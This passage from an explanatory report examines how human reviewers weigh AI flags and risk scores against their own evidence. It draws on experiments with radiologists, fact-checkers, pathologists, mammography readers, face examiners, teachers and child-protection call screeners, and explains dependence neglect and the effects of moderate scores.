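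Suppose a reviewer gives each of 100 cases a 20% chance of being real, and 20 of them are real. The tool puts a moderate flag on some of the 100, and the flag has the same likelihood ratio, 5.44, as in the earlier example of 10,000 cases. If the tool's information is independent of hers, the flag raises the odds that a flagged case is real from 0.25 to 1.36, which is a probability of 58%.

Now suppose the tool reacts to much the same things as she does. It flags 12 of the 20 real cases, but also 32 of the 80 others, because the features that made her a little suspicious also set off the tool. Among these cases, the flag is only 1.5 times as common when the problem is real (60% against 40%). Of the 44 flagged cases, 12 are real, so the correct probability for a flagged case is 27%.

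A reviewer who overlooks the overlap would estimate 58%. One who also gives the flag only half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5) would estimate 37%, which is still ten points too high. If a miss is twice as bad as a false action, she should act only above 33%, so she would act on a case that she should have let pass.

### When a moderate flag should lower the estimate

Because of this overlap, a moderate flag can even lower the reviewer's estimate. Take another invented group of 100 cases, which look bad enough that the reviewer gives each a 60% chance of having the problem. When a case looks this bad and really has the problem, the tool usually gives it a high score. Suppose that only 15 of the 60 real cases get a moderate score, compared with 20 of the 40 others. A moderate score is then half as common in real cases as in the others, and the reviewer's estimate should fall to 43% (15 of 35).

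A reviewer who treats the flag as separate evidence would instead go up to 89%, or to 78% if she gives it half weight. Both moves are in the wrong direction. This is a particular danger with moderate scores. A very high or very low score is usually evidence for the same conclusion whatever the reviewer has seen, but a moderate score can be a reason to be more suspicious of a case that looks harmless and less suspicious of one that looks terrible.

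Agarwal and colleagues prove that a reviewer whose only mistake is automation neglect never makes worse decisions with the AI than without it. She adjusts her judgment in the right direction, but too little, so whenever the flag changes her decision, it would have changed a perfect reviewer's too. But they also prove that if a reviewer shows dependence neglect, some combinations of evidence will lead her to a worse decision with the flag than without it, however little weight she gives the flag.

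So telling reviewers to be more sceptical of a tool would reduce these errors but not eliminate them. To eliminate them, a reviewer would have to know how much of the score is based on evidence she has already considered, and few displays let her find out.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers and the rest from a hospital group in Vietnam. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past Stanford patients. For each possible abnormality, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

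The AI was CheXpert, a program trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each abnormality based only on the image. The radiologists knew this, and during their training they saw the program's output for fifty example patients.

The researchers had radiologists assess images with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The history provided independent evidence, including the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This evidence can change what an image means. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, and more likely to be cancer if not.

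One group of radiologists read every X-ray in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier ones. Another group read each X-ray first without the AI and then with it. Each radiologist in these groups therefore judged the same image with and without a score, as the formula requires.

The AI seemed good enough to help. It scored 0.85 on a standard measure of how well someone ranks cases with an abnormality above cases without it, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. That was better than 78% of the radiologists. A perfect combination of the AI's score and the radiologist's own opinion would have scored 0.88, better than 86% of them.

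The radiologists used the AI's predictions, moving their own probabilities about 18% closer to them when they could see them, but on average their diagnoses were no more accurate. Without the AI or the history, their probabilities were on average 0.226 away from the correct answer, counting "present" as 1 and "absent" as 0. The AI increased this error by 0.003, which is well within the margin of error. It also made the radiologists about 4% slower.

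The clinical history did help, reducing the average distance by 4%. The effect was small, but it came from a few notes and test results, while a program that outperformed most of the radiologists had no detectable benefit. The history also did not help the radiologists make better use of the AI.

### Where the AI helped and where it did harm

The effect averaged about zero, but it was positive at some AI scores and negative at others. When the AI gave an abnormality a probability below 20%, the radiologists who saw the score did better. When it gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they did worse, in the probabilities they reported and their decisions about treatment. Between 60% and 80% they seemed to improve again, but there were too few of these cases to be sure, and even fewer above 80%.

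The harmful range closely matches what this report calls the moderate band. The abnormalities in the main analysis were present in about 15% of cases, so a score of 40% was a real warning, even though it meant the abnormality was more likely absent than present. Seeing such a score made the radiologists raise their estimates on average. But according to Agarwal and colleagues' statistical model, a perfect reviewer would have lowered them, because the radiologists had already noticed something in these images and a middling score should have reassured them.

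To find out why, the researchers first estimated how much the AI's score added to what each radiologist had already seen. They trained a program to predict the correct diagnosis from the AI's score and the radiologist's unaided opinion, then compared its predictions with the radiologists' answers when they saw the score. Of the three versions of the formula they tried, one assumes that radiologists treat the AI's evidence as separate from their own, and the other two assume that radiologists allow for the overlap.

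The model with dependence neglect fitted the data far better, with *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. The radiologists gave their own opinion nearly its full weight and the AI's score about a quarter of the weight it should have had, while treating the score as entirely new information. In the model that fully allows for overlap, *b* is 0.53, so the exact amount of underweighting depends on the model, but the conclusion that *b* is smaller than *d* does not. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues used a different machine-learning method for the key step and also found both mistakes.

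With these weights, a reviewer in the earlier examples who starts at 20% and sees the moderate flag would go to 31%. If the flag is independent of what she has seen, she should go to 58%, so 31% is much too low. If it overlaps with what she has seen, she should go to 27%, so 31% is slightly too high. The reviewer who starts at 60% would go up to 69% but should drop to 43%.

Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the radiologists' readings by how the assumption of independence would affect them. The table shows how the AI changed the readings' distance from the correct answer. Negative values are improvements.

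| If the radiologist treats the score as independent | Share of readings | Actual change | Change for a perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It points the right way and its strength is not exaggerated | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| It points the right way but looks stronger than it is | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| It points the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The assumption exaggerated or reversed the meaning of the score in three quarters of the readings, and in those readings the radiologists did worse with the AI. Weighted by their shares, the three effects almost exactly cancel, which explains why there was no average gain. The most striking result is in the last row, where the score had useful information and a perfect reviewer would have improved a good deal, but the radiologists got worse.

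Radiologists varied widely, and 48% improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses that found neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Radiologists who had a realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

Poorly calibrated scores may also have contributed to the harm. In the largest part of the experiment, the AI's average prediction was about 0.31, roughly twice the share of cases in which the abnormalities were present. If that average covers the same two abnormalities as the main results, the displayed scores were too high, and a radiologist who took a score of 40% at face value was misled by poor calibration as well as by double counting. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the tool behaves. The difference matters to an organisation because correcting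 the displayed scores would be far easier than changing how people reason.

### How far the results depend on the panel

Nobody knows for certain which abnormalities these patients had. Most chest conditions have no definitive test apart from imaging, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients whose scans already look worrying. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to read every case with the clinical history. They counted an abnormality as present if the radiologists' average probability was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the panel.

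Classifying doubtful cases as yes or no could in principle have produced the main result, the harm from moderate scores, by itself. An image that gets a moderate AI score is probably hard for experts too. If the panel's average was 52%, the case counts as a definite yes, and a radiologist who sensibly says 45% looks wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues checked this in several ways. They dropped the cases where the panel's average could not be distinguished from 50%, which left about 73% of the cases. They also replaced the panel's yes-or-no answer with its average probability, lowered the threshold from 50% to 30%, and replaced the panel with the other participants in the experiment. They report the same general pattern each time, in which confident scores helped and uncertain ones did harm.

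The AI's average effect was less stable, but it was never a large benefit. Judged against the panel's average probability, the radiologists did very slightly better with the AI. Judged against the opinion of other participants who had seen only the X-ray, they did clearly worse, by 0.019. That second comparison is a little unfair to the AI, because it counts radiologists as more accurate when they agree with people who had not seen the AI's scores.

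The claim that the AI was better than most radiologists is much weaker. The AI's rank fell from the 78th percentile to the 61st when only clear cases counted, and to between the 43rd and 48th when the other participants' judgments were used as the standard. It is safer to say the AI was about as good as a typical radiologist. That makes it less surprising that radiologists gained so little from the AI, and their reluctance to follow it looks more reasonable. It doesn't explain why the middling scores made them perform worse.

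The researchers did not register their analysis of the formula in advance, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the main comparisons. But carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the results, because the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same scans at Stanford, and paying them for accuracy made no significant difference.

Agarwal and colleagues used these results to calculate who should read each X-ray. For one abnormality, the best arrangement gave most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's score. When they treated missing the abnormality as very harmful, radiologists took part in about half the cases, usually without the score.

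### Fact-checkers and uncertain scores

Two of the same economists reached a milder conclusion about uncertain scores in a different task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked members of the public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw an estimate of the probability that each statement was true from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model without internet access. They could search the web before giving their own probability. They earned money for being right and saw the correct answer after every statement.

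The researchers had calibrated the AI's scores and the participants knew this, so poor calibration can't explain what they did with the scores.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But they and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's score was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their own knowledge and searches clearly helped. When the score was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had copied the AI.

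The economists used these results to design five ways of dividing the work and tested them on about 2,000 new participants. In two of the five, the AI decided the clear cases and people decided only the uncertain ones. The table includes the AI working alone for comparison.

| Arrangement | What participants saw | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Only the share of all statements that are true | 68.9% |
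| People decide everything | The exact score | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three signals ("stoplight") | 72.5% |
| AI alone | – | 73.3% |
| AI decides clear cases, people the rest | Only the share of the remaining statements that are true | 74.7% |
| AI decides clear cases, people the rest | The exact score | 74.9% |

In the last two rows, people who could see the uncertain scores did 0.2 percentage points better than people who couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the uncertain scores did no harm here, unlike in radiology, but they added almost nothing. Most of the AI's benefit came from its confident scores.

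The "stoplight" display is the closest of the five to a system of high, moderate and low flags. It divided the scores into three groups, with thresholds at 40% and 68%, and showed only the group's average (24%, 57% or 81%). Participants did as well with the averages as with the exact scores, so a tool with a few bands needn't be much less useful than one that reports every percentage point. But participants saw numbers rather than colours or words, because the researchers wanted to avoid the effects of wording. We therefore can't infer from this result how a teacher will respond to "moderately confident".

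Moderate flags can still be useful in other settings, because a score is informative when it is far from the base rate, whether or not it is far from 50%. In this experiment, about 35% of all statements were false, compared with 43% of those in the uncertain group. As a flag for false statements, an uncertain score therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, compared with 5.4 for the moderate flag in the invented example. Where problems are rare, a flag can be far more informative than the uncertain scores these fact-checkers saw, even if the flagged case is still probably fine.

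Reassuringly, people kept working when the score was uncertain. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the score was 50%. For scores between 25% and 75%, seeing the score shortened the time by only about a second, which was not a significant difference, and the quality of people's own information did not suffer. Similarly, the Berlin students checked doubtful alarms more readily than alarms that were nearly always right.

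In their August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would change with a much better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The best arrangement would still leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but people would improve the overall result by only 0.4 percentage points. This projection assumes that people would respond to a given score from the new model as they did to the same score from the old one. The team also checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors and found that the answer recorded as correct was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

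### Overconfidence instead of distrust

The fact-checkers, like the radiologists, adjusted their judgments too little towards the AI's. They may have underrated the AI or overrated their own judgment. The two explanations predict the same answer in many cases, but they call for different remedies.

The participants' answers suggest that they overestimated their own judgment. Statements they called definitely false were true 29% of the time, and those they called definitely true were false 16% of the time.

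To measure the two causes separately, the economists needed to know what participants privately believed when they saw the AI's score. They inferred this by matching answers from people who saw the scores with answers from people who didn't. They assumed, for example, that someone whose private belief in a statement was stronger than that of 70% of participants would also give a higher answer than 70% of them after seeing the score. The method depends on everyone combining the evidence by the same rule, which can't be exactly true.

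Participants gave the AI's score almost as much weight as they should have, but gave their own information far too much. If they had weighed their own information correctly, they would have been right 1.7 percentage points more often. Correcting the weight they gave the AI's score would have added only 0.1 points. A perfect reviewer would have been right 2.2 points more often than the participants were.

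In the formula, the fact-checkers' *b* was 0.8 and the weight on their own evidence was 1.6, compared with 0.26 and 0.88 for the radiologists. The fact-checking paper uses a slightly different AI term, so the comparison is rough. A reviewer who starts at 20% and sees an independent flag with a likelihood ratio of 5.4 should end at 58%. She would end at 31% with the radiologists' weights and at 30% with the fact-checkers' weights. A manager who saw only these final answers would think the two groups had the same problem, but the radiologists mainly gave the flag too little weight, while the fact-checkers mainly gave their own evidence too much.

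The two papers also define neglect differently. In the radiology paper, "automation neglect" means giving the AI less weight than one's own judgment. In the fact-checking paper, "AI neglect" means giving the AI less weight than a perfect reviewer would. The fact-checkers showed neglect by the first definition but very little by the second, so a report that people "neglect" a tool's advice is ambiguous unless it specifies which definition it uses.

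Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are open to advice but overrate themselves. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in many other ways. The fact-checkers had calibrated scores and saw the right answer after each statement, so they could learn how reliable the scores were. The radiologists had to rely on their training session. The fact-checkers may have used the AI's scores so sensibly because of this feedback, not because they were amateurs.

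### Pathologists who changed their minds

Pathologists often have to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained experts to do this for 20 images each. The experts first worked alone, then assessed the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside them. They had a time limit for half the images in each round.

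On average, the experts did better with the AI. But in about 7% of cases (about 40 of 560 pairs of estimates), an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing its bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier studies in other branches of medicine that found rates of 6% to 11%.

These were commission errors, and their rate counts only the changes for the worse. Since the experts' average performance improved, the AI must have more than offset these errors by reducing others. Some of the reversals might have happened without the AI, because people who repeat a difficult estimate after two weeks rarely give exactly the same answer. The experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided, so we can't tell how many would have.

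Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much the AI's number influenced the final answer. A common measure, the *weight of advice*, is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and then settles on 50% has a weight of advice of one half. In other research, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted almost as much as the expert's own first estimate.

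They describe this as anchoring, the habit of staying too close to a number one has been shown. The weight alone doesn't prove anchoring. If two estimates are independent and equally accurate, the best policy is to average them, which gives the advice a weight of one half. If the AI is more accurate than the expert, its estimate should get more than half the weight. The pathologists' weights could reflect bias or a sensible compromise, and finding out which requires a comparison like the one in the radiology experiment.

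The time-pressure results are better evidence of a problem. With less time, the experts relied more on the AI, even though it was no more accurate. They didn't switch from a right answer to a wrong one more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

### Comparing the three experiments

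In all three experiments, people moved towards the AI's answer but gave more weight to their own. Radiologists weighted their own opinion about 3.4 times as heavily as the AI's score, fact-checkers twice as heavily, and pathologists slightly more heavily. These figures come from different scales, so only their order is worth comparing. No group ignored the AI or simply obeyed it, so neither automation neglect nor automation bias describes well how people treat AI advice in general.

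On average, the advice helped the pathologists and fact-checkers but not the radiologists. This may partly depend on how much the tool's information overlapped with the person's own. The radiologists' and CheXpert's assessments were based on the same image and were strongly related, even among cases with the same correct answer. The fact-checkers could search the web, while GPT-4o relied on its training, and their assessments were only weakly related (correlations of 0.13 and 0.20). Fact-checkers could therefore treat the score as independent evidence with little error, but it would be a serious mistake for radiologists to do so.

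This explanation doesn't obviously cover the pathologists, who also looked at the same images as their AI and still benefited. But they were estimating a percentage, not deciding whether something was there. When one estimate is too high and another is too low, averaging them brings them closer to the truth, even if both are based on the same image. Errors have less chance to cancel this way with a yes-or-no flag. The pathology experiment also didn't examine uncertain AI predictions separately, so the average improvement could hide the same kind of harm the radiologists suffered.

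These causes call for different fixes. Fact-checkers who overrate themselves need to see how often they are wrong. Radiologists who double count need evidence that the tool doesn't have, or a display that shows what a given score means for a case they already find suspicious. Urging either group to trust the AI more could backfire. If the radiologists had given the scores full weight while still treating them as independent of their own evidence, the misleading mid-range scores would have shifted their judgments four times as much.

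None of the experiments involved a problem as rare as most fraud or serious child abuse. Abnormalities were present in 15% of the radiologists' cases, and a third of the fact-checkers' statements were false, so both groups saw real problems often enough to have reason to stay alert. A reviewer who finds something in only one case out of fifty may weigh a moderate score differently, or may look less carefully before forming her own opinion.

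## How a flag changes what the reviewer looks for and sees

The updating formula assumes that the reviewer would gather the same evidence with or without a flag. In most workplaces the flag is already on the screen when she opens the case, and it can influence what she notices. She may search less because the tool found nothing, or look mainly where it points. She may also read an ambiguous detail as a bad sign because of the flag. A teacher who opens a pupil's revision history after seeing a flag may take a long pasted paragraph for chatbot text, when she might otherwise have assumed that the pupil had moved it from another file. The flag has then partly shaped her evidence, even though the detector never had the revision history.

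The moderate band in the invented example had 900 cases, of which 90 were real. Suppose a reviewer checks each case for a telltale sign. If she doesn't know about the flags, she sees the sign in 70% of the real cases and 20% of the others. That is 63 real cases and 162 false ones, so a case in which she sees the sign has a 28% chance of being real. If she knows about the flags, she is readier to see the sign, and sees it in 80% of the real cases and 50% of the others. That is 72 real cases and 405 false ones, so a case in which she sees the sign has only a 15% chance of being real.

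If a miss is five times as bad as a false action, as assumed earlier, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real problem is above about 17%. The reviewer would therefore be right to act on the sign in the first situation and wrong in the second, though she would probably feel equally sure in both. Knowing about the flags helped her find nine more real problems, but it also made the sign much weaker evidence.

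### Cancers that the AI failed to mark

Some AI tools for breast screening add a *prompt* to the mammogram, which flags one region of the image and scores how suspicious it looks. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used eye-tracking cameras to study how wrong or missing prompts affect the people who read these images.

Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI tool from Lunit. The tool put a prompt on any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, a low threshold that lets many weak flags through. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the tool would often be wrong. It marked 26 of the 40 cancers and put false prompts on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

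The missing prompts did the most harm. Reading alone, the median reader found 71% of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, or about ten. When the same readers used the AI six weeks later, the median fell to 39%, or five or six. The added misses were omission errors by experienced readers.

Surprisingly, readers cleared more of the healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked when they could see its prompts. Reading alone, the median reader cleared only 21% of these 14 mammograms, so the images looked suspicious to people too. With the AI, the figure rose to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full study, describes one normal mammogram with three prompts, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone, and two did when they could see the prompts.

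Taib and colleagues suggest that readers may dismiss false prompts, but this can't fully explain why readers did better with the prompts than alone, since ignoring them would only have matched their unaided performance. A score as low as 35 may have reassured readers who already found the region worrying, although the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment tended to respond to middling scores in the opposite way.

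Both results could also have occurred if the readers called fewer women back in the second round whatever the AI showed. The study had no group that read the images twice without AI, so it can't rule this out. The eye-tracking data are some evidence against it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers found changes in visual search only where the AI was wrong. If the readers had been bored or in a hurry the second time, their search should have changed on all the images.

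Readers' search changed little with the AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On the mammograms with false prompts, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. (AuntMinnie links the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract links them to the false prompts.) Hall quotes the researchers as saying that reduced search effort led to undetected lesions. But over a 25-second reading, readers would make less than one fixation fewer with the AI, which seems too small a difference to explain four or five extra missed cancers per reader. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and judged it harmless because it had no prompt.

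A reader can't tell in advance whether a missing prompt is a mistake, so she probably also searches less on healthy mammograms without prompts, where searching less does no harm. The test set had only six such mammograms, too few to show the effect.

The harm this would do in a clinic depends on how many cancers the tool misses. In the invented example, 30 of the 200 real problems were in the unflagged group. If reviewers looked at every case and their detection rate in that group fell from 71% to 39%, they would miss 18 of the 30 instead of nine. That loss could cancel much of the benefit from the flagged cases, and an audit of the flags would not reveal it.

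Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors set thresholds to reduce missed cancers, since readers seem able to handle false prompts. They also warn against showing more prompts, because the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. These aims conflict, because a threshold that misses fewer cancers also produces more prompts from the same tool. Images with many prompts may also take longer simply because they are harder to read.

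Prompts can also improve a search. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, an eye-tracking study in *Radiology*, compared 12 breast-screening radiologists with and without an AI tool that scored regions from 1 to 100. The Radiological Society of North America (2025), which publishes the journal, reports that the radiologists detected cancer more accurately with the tool and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas. This is compatible with the study by Taib and colleagues, because guiding a reader's attention helps when the tool points to the cancer but may lead her to miss the cancer when it doesn't.

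Readers also overrule correct prompts. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a British study, replaced the second of two human readers with AI and had people settle the disagreements. Those people overruled the AI on some women who were later found to have cancer, even though it had marked the correct place in about half of these cases.

### Wrong ratings and experienced readers

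An earlier mammography experiment found a much larger effect from wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The researchers had made up the system and chosen its ratings themselves, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

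The 2025 experiment in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also compared readers by experience. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) on brain scans. Each read 20 scans with and without AI, and on some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table shows the results of both experiments.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | Same scans with a false AI finding |
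|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammography columns compare results under correct and wrong AI ratings, so they don't show how much of the difference is harm from the wrong ratings. Correct ratings probably raised the first figure above what the radiologists would have scored alone, and wrong ratings lowered the second. The brain-scan columns compare the same scans with and without AI, but each row is based on only 30 readings.

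Experience helped in both experiments. The false aneurysms did not sway very experienced readers, but even they gave the correct BI-RADS rating less than half the time when the AI's was wrong. The kind of advice may explain the difference. A mark on an artery directs the reader to one spot, and an expert can often tell whether it is an aneurysm. A BI-RADS rating sums up a whole image on a scale where neighbouring categories are hard to tell apart, so the reader has less to check it against.

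The supposed AI in the mammography experiment was right on 28 of the 40 later images, or 70%. That made it moderately reliable, but the ten correct answers at the start made it look much better. The radiologists saw nothing on the screen to indicate which ratings to doubt, so the experiment can't show what they would have done with an accurate label of moderate confidence.

In a smaller study in Milan, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with deliberately misleading AI advice. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports automation bias in 36.1% of the misleading cases when the AI gave no explanation, with the least experienced radiologists most affected. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* notes that the most experienced group still made a biased decision in about one in six misleading cases when the tool added a heatmap of the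 regions behind its advice. Because there were only six radiologists, one person could account for much of the difference between groups.

### Faces with a label attached

Face comparison is a good test of whether a flag affects perception itself, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and researchers can attach any label or score they like. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), 149 participants acted as forensic examiners. They compared a picture of a criminal with three candidates that facial recognition software had supposedly found.

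In one task, the researchers gave each candidate a high, medium or low confidence score at random. Participants rated whichever candidate had the high score as looking most like the criminal. In the other task, the researchers randomly assigned biographical details to the candidates instead. Participants most often misidentified the candidate whose details suggested guilt, such as a record of similar crimes.

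The participants could not have known that the scores were meaningless, so it was reasonable for them to let a high score affect their decision about who the criminal was. But the score also affected their answers about how similar the faces looked, which should have depended only on the photographs. A detective who reports that the software gave a man a high score and that the man looks like the suspect may therefore be counting one piece of evidence twice, which could lead to an arrest.

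Other experiments used a verdict instead of a score. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces labelled as the same person, different people or unresolved. Across three experiments, people were less accurate on the pairs with a wrong label. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early study of this kind, in which 60% of the labels were correct, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved. People followed the labels even when told to ignore them. This is stronger evidence of a change in judgment than the random scores provide, because someone trying to disregard a label has no reason to give it weight.

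A person's decision seems to sway reviewers about as much as a computer's does. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some thought they were reviewing a computer's decisions, and others a person's. The decisions shifted ratings by a similar amount in both groups. If this holds more widely, a note from a colleague would have the same effect as a flag from a machine, and much of what researchers call automation bias would be ordinary suggestibility.

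Labels have more influence when the evidence is poor, as *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found when masks covered part of the faces. The title of the time-pressure study indicates that people also rely more on the software when they have to hurry, as the pathologists did. Both findings are a concern for moderate flags because these often mark cases that are hard for the reviewer too.

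Showing reviewers a score instead of a verdict may help a little. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used the actual output of a face recognition system that made no errors on their photographs. Only 10% of the pairs showed different people. Some participants saw the system's similarity score and others saw only its decision. Both groups were equally accurate, and no participant did as well as the system alone. But those who saw only the decision leaned more towards answering "match" and were overconfident on the difficult pairs. Unlike a verdict, a score shows when a pair is close to the threshold.

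### Harsh and lenient marks

The studies so far don't show whether people would defer to a wrong recommendation when the evidence against it was easy to see. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by asking 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to review a pupil's answers to an exercise in the teacher's own subject. The teachers saw a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the five parts of the answer were right, then gave their own mark.

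The researchers randomly attributed the suggested mark to either a colleague or an AI system. They also randomly varied the checklist so that the same mark was either too harsh or too lenient. The fair mark was 8 with four parts right and 2 with one part right. They preregistered the experiment and measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

| The suggested mark of 5 was | Fair mark | Average distance from it, mark from "colleague" | Average distance from it, mark from "AI" |
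|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected less of the error in an overly harsh mark when they thought the mark came from an AI rather than a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that 0.30 points more of the error remained (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is 22% of the error that remained when the mark was attributed to a colleague. The unadjusted difference in the table is 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient marks, the supposed source made no significant difference.

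The suggested mark affected teachers' grades more than its source did. The suggestion was three points wrong in every version, so teachers who ignored it and followed the checklist would have had an average distance from the fair grade of about zero. Instead, around half of the error remained in their grades when the suggestion was too harsh, and about 60% when it was too lenient, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague. With lenient AI marks, the teachers' grades were still an average of 1.81 points from the fair grade, although the paper describes the teachers as correcting those marks back to it.

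Some of the remaining distance may be honest disagreement. A teacher might reasonably think one part of the exercise matters more, or want to be kind to a pupil who got almost everything wrong. Goulas and colleagues moved the fair mark up and down by a point and found the same pattern for the harsh AI marks.

They attribute the result to the teachers' opinions of the grader, and estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect with harsh marks. This explanation is less certain than the result. The teachers gave their opinions after marking, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. The paper also states that teachers thought the human graders were more able than the AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more competent. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust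 AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues caution that the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers.

If the result extends to flags, it is bad news for people whom a tool wrongly accuses, since most flags are harsh by nature. But people don't always follow harsh errors more readily than lenient ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained human mistakes. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were too light for violent offences and to discount those that were too heavy. They may have differed from the teachers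 because a judge has to answer in public for a heavy sentence, while the teachers were only filling in a survey.

### Call screeners who could open the records

De-Arteaga and colleagues' study is the strongest evidence that reviewers can resist wrong scores. Child-protection hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to *screen in* a call, which means sending someone to investigate the family. Since August 2016, a statistical model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the children and adults involved.

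For more than a year, a fault made the system read some of those records as zero, so the workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the correct scores. Most of the errors were small, but some were large, and researchers could never have introduced them deliberately in such serious cases. The study covered 11,802 calls, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

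Besides seeing the score, the workers had heard the caller's account, which the model did not use, and could look up the family's records themselves. The fault affected the data going into the score but not those records, so a worker who looked up a family with a long history would still see that history.

The workers did use the tool. Their choices followed the risk scores more closely after it arrived, although they screened in about 45% of calls both before and after. They also screened in many calls whose displayed scores were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Among calls that belonged in the highest-risk group, they were about as likely to screen in those with displayed scores more than 12 points too low as those with correct scores.

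They were less successful with scores that were too high. In most of the range, including the moderate scores from 11 to 15, they screened in overrated calls about as often as correctly scored ones. They clearly screened in fewer overrated calls only at the top of the scale.

The highest scores also came with a stronger flag. If the model scored a child's risk of being removed from home at 18 or higher, the system labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated. Workers still screened in only 66% of the calls with this label, and 57% of those labelled by mistake.

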